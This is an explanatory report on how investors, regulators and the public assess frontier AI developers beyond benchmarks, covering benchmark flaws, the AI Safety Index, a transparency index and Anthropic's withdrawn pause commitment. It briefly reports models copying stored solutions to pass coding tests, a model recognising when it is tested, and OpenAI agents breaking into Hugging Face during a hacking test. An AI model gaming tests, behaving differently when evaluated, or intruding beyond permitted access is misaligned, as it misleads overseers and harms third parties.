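# How investors, regulators and the public judge frontier AI developers beyond capability benchmarks

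## What capability benchmarks leave out

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People have long compared these companies by their models' scores on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or software features to build.

During 2025 and 2026, investors, regulators and the public also judged frontier AI developers on matters that test scores do not cover, such as who controls the company, what it has promised on safety and how it behaves when something goes wrong. Capability still mattered. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the November 2026 launch page for two models, leads with better results at lower cost and has a section on safety further down. In the same month, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as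 OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index of model performance. Both companies cite the index, which suggests that customers pay attention to it.

### Why scores separate companies poorly

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models get nearly every question right, so their scores no longer show which is better. Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, became saturated in little more than a year. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI opened to outside developers that October, solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, reached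 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the tier saturated.

The last figure comes from a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Part of the final jump may therefore be due to the correction, but the rise from 5% to 38% came before it.

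FrontierMath scores also do not show that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, along with their solutions. The results give no sign that this access gave OpenAI an unfair advantage. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, though with so few problems the difference was not statistically significant.

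When several companies score close together at the top of a benchmark, a buyer learns little from their order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) looked at Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer and the votes produce a rating like a chess player's. In March 2026 Anthropic stood at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. The top four spanned 22 points, down from about 97 a year earlier. On the usual chess scale, a 22-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53 times in 100. Stanford HAI concluded that capability was "no longer a clear differentiator" and expected cost, reliability and usefulness to matter more. Governance is not on that list, so the close ratings are not evidence that anyone has started choosing between developers on their safety promises, and such evidence has to come from actual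 decisions.

Some benchmark tasks are also faulty. In SWE-bench Pro, a model must add a new feature to a software project, and automatic tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro to other developers as the replacement for an older test that OpenAI considered spoiled. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A software-assisted review counted 27.4%, and human engineers, five to a task, counted 34.1%. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

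The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Tests that check too little may explain some of these passes, and copying may explain more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' stored histories.

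Even with sound tasks, the score depends on how the tester runs the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day. The difference comes from the harness, the software that feeds the game to the model and carries information from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra still scored 96.7% with the reasoning setting switched off.

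Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and the other as a measure of what a model can do with its maker's own setup. Scores can mislead when they are quoted without their test conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses. TNW acknowledged that it had published the comparison too. On the same harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large gain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much test conditions matter.

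Uneven comparisons have continued since. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had scores for all 122 tasks and Anthropic's for only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Those nine tasks are about 7% of the test, enough to widen or narrow the lead noticeably. Epoch AI has started to publish reviews of benchmark quality. In an October batch, one benchmark passed, three had flaws, and Epoch had too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

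Leads are also short. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped it for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the top spot, for a median of about seven weeks. Some of those changes in the lead rest on score differences within the margin of error. The median also understates how long a company can stay ahead, because it measures the leads of individual models. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI stayed on top for at least four months as GPT-5 replaced o3-pro in August 2025 and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 in October.

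Newer results show the same pattern. In late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Within ten days, Google and OpenAI had both released new top models (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

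Who leads also depends on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranked Astra first in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A high rank also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

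Benchmarks are still useful. Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 holds under either harness, and a developer whose models trail by a year will score lower on nearly any test. But scores distinguish the leading companies from the rest much better than they distinguish the leaders from one another.

### What no score can show

Better tests would fix some of these faults, but even perfect benchmark scores would describe only the model. They would not show who inside the company could have stopped the release, whether a safety promise is binding or only a statement of intent, or whether anyone outside would hear of a serious accident. The criteria that address these questions fall into six groups: control of the company, written safety commitments, outside checks, disclosure, limits on use, and conduct after incidents.

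Control concerns who appoints the directors and who can overrule them. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company legally required to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. How much either arrangement restrains a company depends on votes, contracts and who serves as directors and trustees.

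Developers make written safety commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches them. Some frameworks have included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels such as High and Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement, and that the company had applied its strongest safeguards so far.

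Determining whether a model has reached a given level still requires capability testing. OpenAI says it audits coding tests partly because flawed evaluations can distort the safety case for a release. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review from the testing organisation METR, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. OpenAI also reported, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

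Outside checks exist because developers have an interest in the results of their own evaluations. A third-party audit is a check of a developer's safety claims and practices by a body the developer does not control. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester with continuing access inside a developer, before and during training and release. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI now allows some form of embedded evaluation. Much outside testing still depends on the developer's goodwill. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers complained that they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". This dependence is part of the case for audits required by law.

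Disclosure covers what a company tells outsiders and when. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has sections on training data, on OpenAI's internal use of the models and on biological, chemical and cyber risks. The developer writes the card and largely decides what goes into it. Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a prospectus (Form S-1) with the US securities regulator and disclose the risks of its business in it. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the company has a stronger reason to be exact there than in a system card. Stanford HAI counts the most capable models among the least transparent.

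A developer's limits on use are the things it prohibits customers from doing with its models, and the technical blocks that enforce those prohibitions. These limits are separate from capability. Anthropic, for example, sells the same underlying model in two forms that differ in who may use them and for what. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, sold at the same price to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

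Capability benchmarks don't measure how a company responds when its model does harm or escapes control. That response includes how soon the company tells those affected, whether it stops the activity that caused the incident, and whether it lets outsiders investigate. This evidence is scarce because it appears only after a failure. A company with no known incidents may have been careful or lucky, or it may not have disclosed them.

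Some organisations publish scorecards that compare companies on several of these criteria. For the AI Safety Index, for example, experts grade nine companies.

### Who judges, and with what powers

Investors can buy shares, sell them, lend money and vote. Frontier models are expensive to train, so the cost of raising money affects what a developer can build. Investors' votes have less influence where founders or a trust choose most of the board. A private company can also largely choose its investors, and ordinary savers can usually buy shares only once it lists on a stock market.

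Regulators can require a company to do something, investigate whether it did, and fine it if it did not. Unlike the testers in Axios' account, they do not need the company's consent. But they can act only where a law gives them authority, and legislators often write the law before anyone knows what the next model will do. Regulators may have no authority over an unwise or broken promise unless it misled someone or a statute covers it.

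The public can use or abandon a product, sue its developer, and elect governments. Many customers cancelling at once reduces revenue, which investors notice. A lawsuit can bring out internal documents that no system card contains. Elections are slower, but they decide who writes the laws that regulators apply. The same person may own shares in a developer through a pension fund, subscribe to a chatbot, and vote.

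## The AI Safety Index: experts grade nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the five best-known frontier developers, three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and France's Mistral on how they handle the risks of their models. This edition, published in July 2026, is the fourth since late 2024. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute is a nonprofit that has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI. It has no authority over the companies, but it hopes that visible, comparable grades will put reputational pressure on them, because competition may otherwise reward profit over safety.

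The institute chose which companies to grade partly by capability, starting from Arena's ranking by users' votes as of 11 April 2026. It also considered whether a company was still investing in new frontier models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

### How the reviewers reach a grade

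The institute's staff first gather evidence on 37 indicators, which fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): how a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
- Current Harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, user privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the published framework, judged on a list of indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also publishes its own ratings.
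- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): what the company publishes, which voluntary codes it has joined and how it lobbies.

Who controls a company takes up little of this list. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and only one concerns legal structure.

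Most of the evidence is public: system cards, research papers, policy documents, interviews and news reports. On 20 April the institute also emailed each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent it to seven reviewers that day. Most are professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance. One leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

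Reviewers graded domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The letters stand for absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could get an A. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a Current Harms grade mostly on test results and another mostly on lawsuits. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten.

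### The grades

The table gives the July 2026 grades. The fourth column has the overall scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December 2025.

| Company | Overall | Score | Score, Dec. 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
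| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
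| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Even the highest-scoring companies got middling grades, and the reviewers explained why in their comments. No company had tested the model under review in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm. Hardly any had let a truly independent body review their safety evaluations. The companies' frameworks seldom gave numerical thresholds, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

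Existential Safety was the weakest domain, as it had been in December, when the companies got only Ds and Fs. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

The reported scores do not quite match the letters in the table. On the American scale that the institute uses, a B+ is worth 3.3 points, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and a D+ 1.3. Anthropic's six letters therefore come to:

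(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The institute reports 2.66. The most likely explanation is that it rounds each domain score down to a letter for the table but uses the unrounded scores for the overall average. Suppose three reviewers give a company B+, B- and B- in one domain. Their average is 2.9, just short of a B, so the table shows a B-, which a reader has to count as 2.7. Neighbouring passing grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, so an average loss of 0.11 per domain is about what rounding down would produce.

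The institute does not state its rounding rule, but it appears to round overall grades down. Anthropic's 2.66 gets a C+, although it is much closer to a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+ and gets a C in the table, though one passage of the institute's text calls it a C+. All nine reported scores are also higher than the average of the printed letter grades, which would be unlikely if the institute rounded to the nearest grade.

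A tiny change in score can change a company's headline grade. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between the two editions because its score fell by 0.03. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a company's grade by a single step of 0.3, the domain score changes by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01, which is the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is much more robust. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers agreed.

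### What changed between editions

The first edition, in late 2024, covered six companies, according to the Future of Life Institute. In the second, published in July 2025, Google DeepMind fell behind OpenAI, as Hardin (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. Google DeepMind has stayed behind OpenAI in both editions since.

Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, only Meta improved. The top three lost 0.07 points or less. DeepSeek lost 0.55, and xAI lost 0.52 and fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of these shifts may come from changes to the index itself, since two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added indicators on past incidents and military work.

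Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same months that it withdrew its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel also found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of those published. The domain's four indicators cover how well a framework identifies, measures, reduces and governs risks. None covers whether the company kept the promises in the previous version, which may be why a company could weaken its main commitment and still get a higher grade.

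### Safety or disclosure?

A company can raise its grade by publishing more, even if it doesn't make its models safer. The three leaders each scored highest in Information Sharing, the only domain in which Mistral did not get an F. If we leave that domain out and average the published letter grades for the other five, Anthropic gets 2.40, OpenAI 1.98, Google DeepMind 1.80 and Meta 1.00. The scores drop, but the order stays the same except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places, so the marks for openness do not explain why Anthropic is first or Mistral last.

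Two of the ten indicators in that domain are harder to defend. Companies earn credit on one by answering the institute's own survey, and on the other by endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute organised that letter but does not say so in its definition of the indicator. A company with a good safety record may still oppose a ban, so this indicator partly measures agreement with the institute's politics.

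These two indicators probably had little effect on the top of the table, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all answered the survey and none of their leaders signed the letter. If a reviewer gave all ten indicators equal weight, these two would make up a fifth of one domain, or about 3% of the overall score. But they could easily have decided fifth place, which Z.ai took by 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the letter, while Alibaba Cloud did neither.

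The other five domains also depend heavily on what companies publish, so removing one domain does not solve the disclosure problem. The Future of Life Institute concedes this in its section on limitations. It says it cannot verify individual claims, has to assume that official reports are true, and often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about them. It therefore chose indicators for which the public evidence shows real differences between companies, which leaves out some important matters, such as how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft.

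The lowest-ranked companies are the hardest to grade. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F. Binding rules and official standards, rather than voluntary promises, govern much of the Chinese companies' conduct, so the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to keep them from marking companies down simply for publishing fewer pledges. It still urged all three Chinese companies to publish a full safety framework.

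A company can also lose marks for disclosing information. OpenAI was the only developer to explain how its external testing relates to its internal use of new models. It acknowledged that some of this testing finished only after broad internal use, and the institute now recommends testing earlier. A competitor with the same practice could have avoided this criticism by not answering.

Some evidence comes from outside the companies. Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are safety benchmarks run by other organisations, and reviewers also used lawsuits and press reports. They credited Meta with a reasonable whistleblowing policy but marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company. Meta's D- in Current Harms reflects a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a higher grade, C-, but a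 company with far more users also has more opportunities to harm someone and be sued.

xAI's F in Current Harms is based on documented harm from its image generator, while Mistral's F in Governance is based mostly on missing information. The three leaders all disclose a good deal, so their grades are better evidence of what the companies do.

Critics can also object to the panel. Axios pointed out that several members, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share significant concerns about advanced AI. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and checked for conflicts of interest, but it accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements. Someone who thinks human extinction is a remote worry might want to drop the Existential Safety domain. Calculated from the published letter grades, that would raise Anthropic's score from 2.55 to 2.80 and OpenAI's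 from 2.10 to 2.26, and the order of the top four would not change. The panel's outlook probably affects how low the grades are more than which company comes first, unless it also influences grades in the other domains.

The grades also went out of date quickly. Days after publication, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The index had ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment, partly for the breadth of its testing. But the reviewers had warned that companies pay too little attention to the risks of models they use internally.

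### An index of disclosure alone

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run a scorecard of companies' transparency, which they do not claim measures safety. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 items of information. Foundation models are general-purpose models on which others can build products. Thirty-four items concern what goes into a model, such as training data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested them. The remaining 36 concern its use, such as how many people use it and how the company enforces its rules.

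A company gets credit for adequate disclosure, whatever the disclosure reveals. For example, one item covers the pay and protections of the people who produce training data. A developer that disclosed low pay would score as well on it as one that disclosed generous pay.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranked IBM first, with 95 out of 100. The mean was 41, and xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Wan and colleagues put Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba in a middle group that averaged 36. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. None of them appears in the AI Safety Index, whose selection of companies starts from the most capable models.

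The two scorecards agree that Anthropic does best among the frontier developers. Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, and more besides. They disagree about several others:

- Google ranks above OpenAI for transparency, while Google DeepMind ranks below OpenAI for safety.
- DeepSeek scored 32 for transparency, just above Meta's 31 and well above Alibaba's 26. In the July 2026 safety grades it ranks below both.
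- xAI had a C for Information Sharing in the December 2025 safety index, level with Google DeepMind. In the same month it came joint last for transparency.

The case of xAI shows how much a company's rating depends on the choice of questions. xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for that edition, which counted in its favour. The transparency index instead covers training data, the risks of models and the steps taken to reduce them, and xAI shared nothing about any of these, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). A reader could not tell from a column headed only "transparency" or "information" whether it measured survey participation or these disclosures.

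### How the companies responded

Mistral was the only company to object publicly to the July 2026 grades when responding to Axios. It argued that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. It said these customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies privately deciding what is safe.

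The objection is partly right. One indicator rewards companies for stopping customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder once the customer has the model. But openness does not explain most of Mistral's result. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include publishing a safety framework, but it had not published one by June 2026. Companies that release a model's weights also do not necessarily explain their practices. Stanford HAI found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, were quite opaque.

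Replies to the December 2025 edition were less specific, and none of the three below disputed a particular grade. Google DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what looked like an automated message. OpenAI told The American Bazaar that it shares its frameworks, evaluations and research to help raise industry standards.

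There is little evidence that a grade has made any company safer. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was affecting discussions inside companies, and cited growing participation as a sign that they care. The clearest example is Meta, which completed the survey by the next edition after the Future of Life Institute urged it to in December. xAI stopped answering in the same period, so the total stayed at five. Cumming (2025), writing for the institute, fairly called the first group of five "a win for transparency", but answering questions about safety does not in itself improve it.

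Whistleblowing is a more promising case. In December the institute credited Anthropic with promising to publish its policy soon, and by July both Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. The survey has 16 questions on the subject, so it may have helped bring this about. But new laws were arriving at the same time, and the institute links the fuller safety frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. It also links some of Meta's change in attitude to a leadership reshuffle.

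The companies have mostly not made the harder changes. In December the institute asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their danger thresholds measurable, and in July it asked all three again. It also repeated its request that DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud publish safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies. Meanwhile, four of the leading companies had weakened their pause commitments.

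There is better evidence that the transparency index had influence, at least for a time. For the 2024 edition, its researchers asked companies to write reports about their own practices. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each, and some set up internal procedures to do so. Wan and colleagues also report that the first edition influenced the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act. This is a different route to influence because legislators can make disclosure mandatory.

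The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The average score fell from 58 to 41, though the researchers had also changed the items and made several of them stricter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little to gain from a very good one. Even AI21 Labs, which scored 66, did not disclose the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, all of which it had published the year before.

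## Safety frameworks and the withdrawn promise to pause

Scorecards grade companies in large part on their written promises, and a company's promises about the most dangerous capabilities are in its safety framework. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and withdrew the best-known promise in it, the commitment to pause.

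### How a framework works

A framework consists mainly of if-then rules that tie each dangerous capability to safeguards the company must have in place before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, is a detailed example.

The two main risks it covered were that a model would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it would automate AI research. Each risk had capability thresholds. A model crossed the first weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. This help was measured against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

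Anthropic ran a full round of tests when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. That meant either a performance gain equivalent to using four times the computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Attackers might steal a model or bypass its safeguards, so the testers had to test versions without safety training. If they could not establish that a model was well below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it.

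Crossing the first weapons threshold triggered a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The safeguards protected against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expected the protection against theft to occupy 5 to 10% of its staff. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need anyone's approval.

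Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of the rewrite that these rules had pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The company switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025 twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. The summit was not the only reason they did so. Anthropic's framework came out eight months before the summit, and Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months of its release.

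METR found that all twelve frameworks included safeguards on released models, but only nine included capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

### What the twelve frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, the nonprofit whose indicators the AI Safety Index uses to assess frameworks, graded all twelve frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each one on 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions. The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

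A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | With every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
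| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the strongest best practice and the widest gap between that and the median, probably because companies can copy it from older industries. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median score was zero. Best practice is weakest in risk analysis. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. A promise to pause depends on defining that limit, because a company that has not decided how much risk is too much cannot say when it would stop.

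The criteria behind the low scores come from industries with decades of practice, and Siméon Campos of SaferAI helped devise them. Stelling and colleagues also graded documents, so a company might do more or less than it has written down.

The finding about wording does not depend on the scores. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. Outsiders cannot predict from such phrases what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitment. This vagueness matters more now that some laws require large developers to publish frameworks.

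In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and giving its reasons for going ahead. Anyone can check whether the reports appear on schedule by looking at the dates on Anthropic's website.

In the other clause, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". An outsider who wanted to check it would run into trouble at every step:

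- A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic decides whether it could. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the company conceded that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".
- The evidence about competitors concerns models they have not released. Outsiders don't have it, and Anthropic may not have much of it either.
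- The policy gives no figure for a significant lead, in months or in anything else, and the test is what Anthropic believes.

If Anthropic carried on training such a model, nobody outside could tell whether it had broken the promise or the promise had never applied.

### What changed in version 3.0

That clause is what remains of a much broader commitment. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that if a model in training became too capable for the company's current security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The table compares the two versions.

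| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training. If temporary measures fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards |
| Competitors without safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements (in a footnote) | No promise to delay |
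| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest AI research threshold | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A threshold, with a written case that the risks are acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model comes out | Risk Reports every three to six months, plus a roadmap of non-binding goals |
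| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Trust if the case rests largely on competitors' risks |

In a footnote to the old version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces this escape clause to the original 2023 policy, where it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the clause in the second version, so the promise to pause had become weaker well before 2026.

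Williams and Freund conclude that the old commitments were all conditional in principle. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had none. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if it has a clear lead or if competitors do the same. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why it was using the exception, whereas it can now proceed without invoking one. It has not, however, lowered the safeguards it already had.

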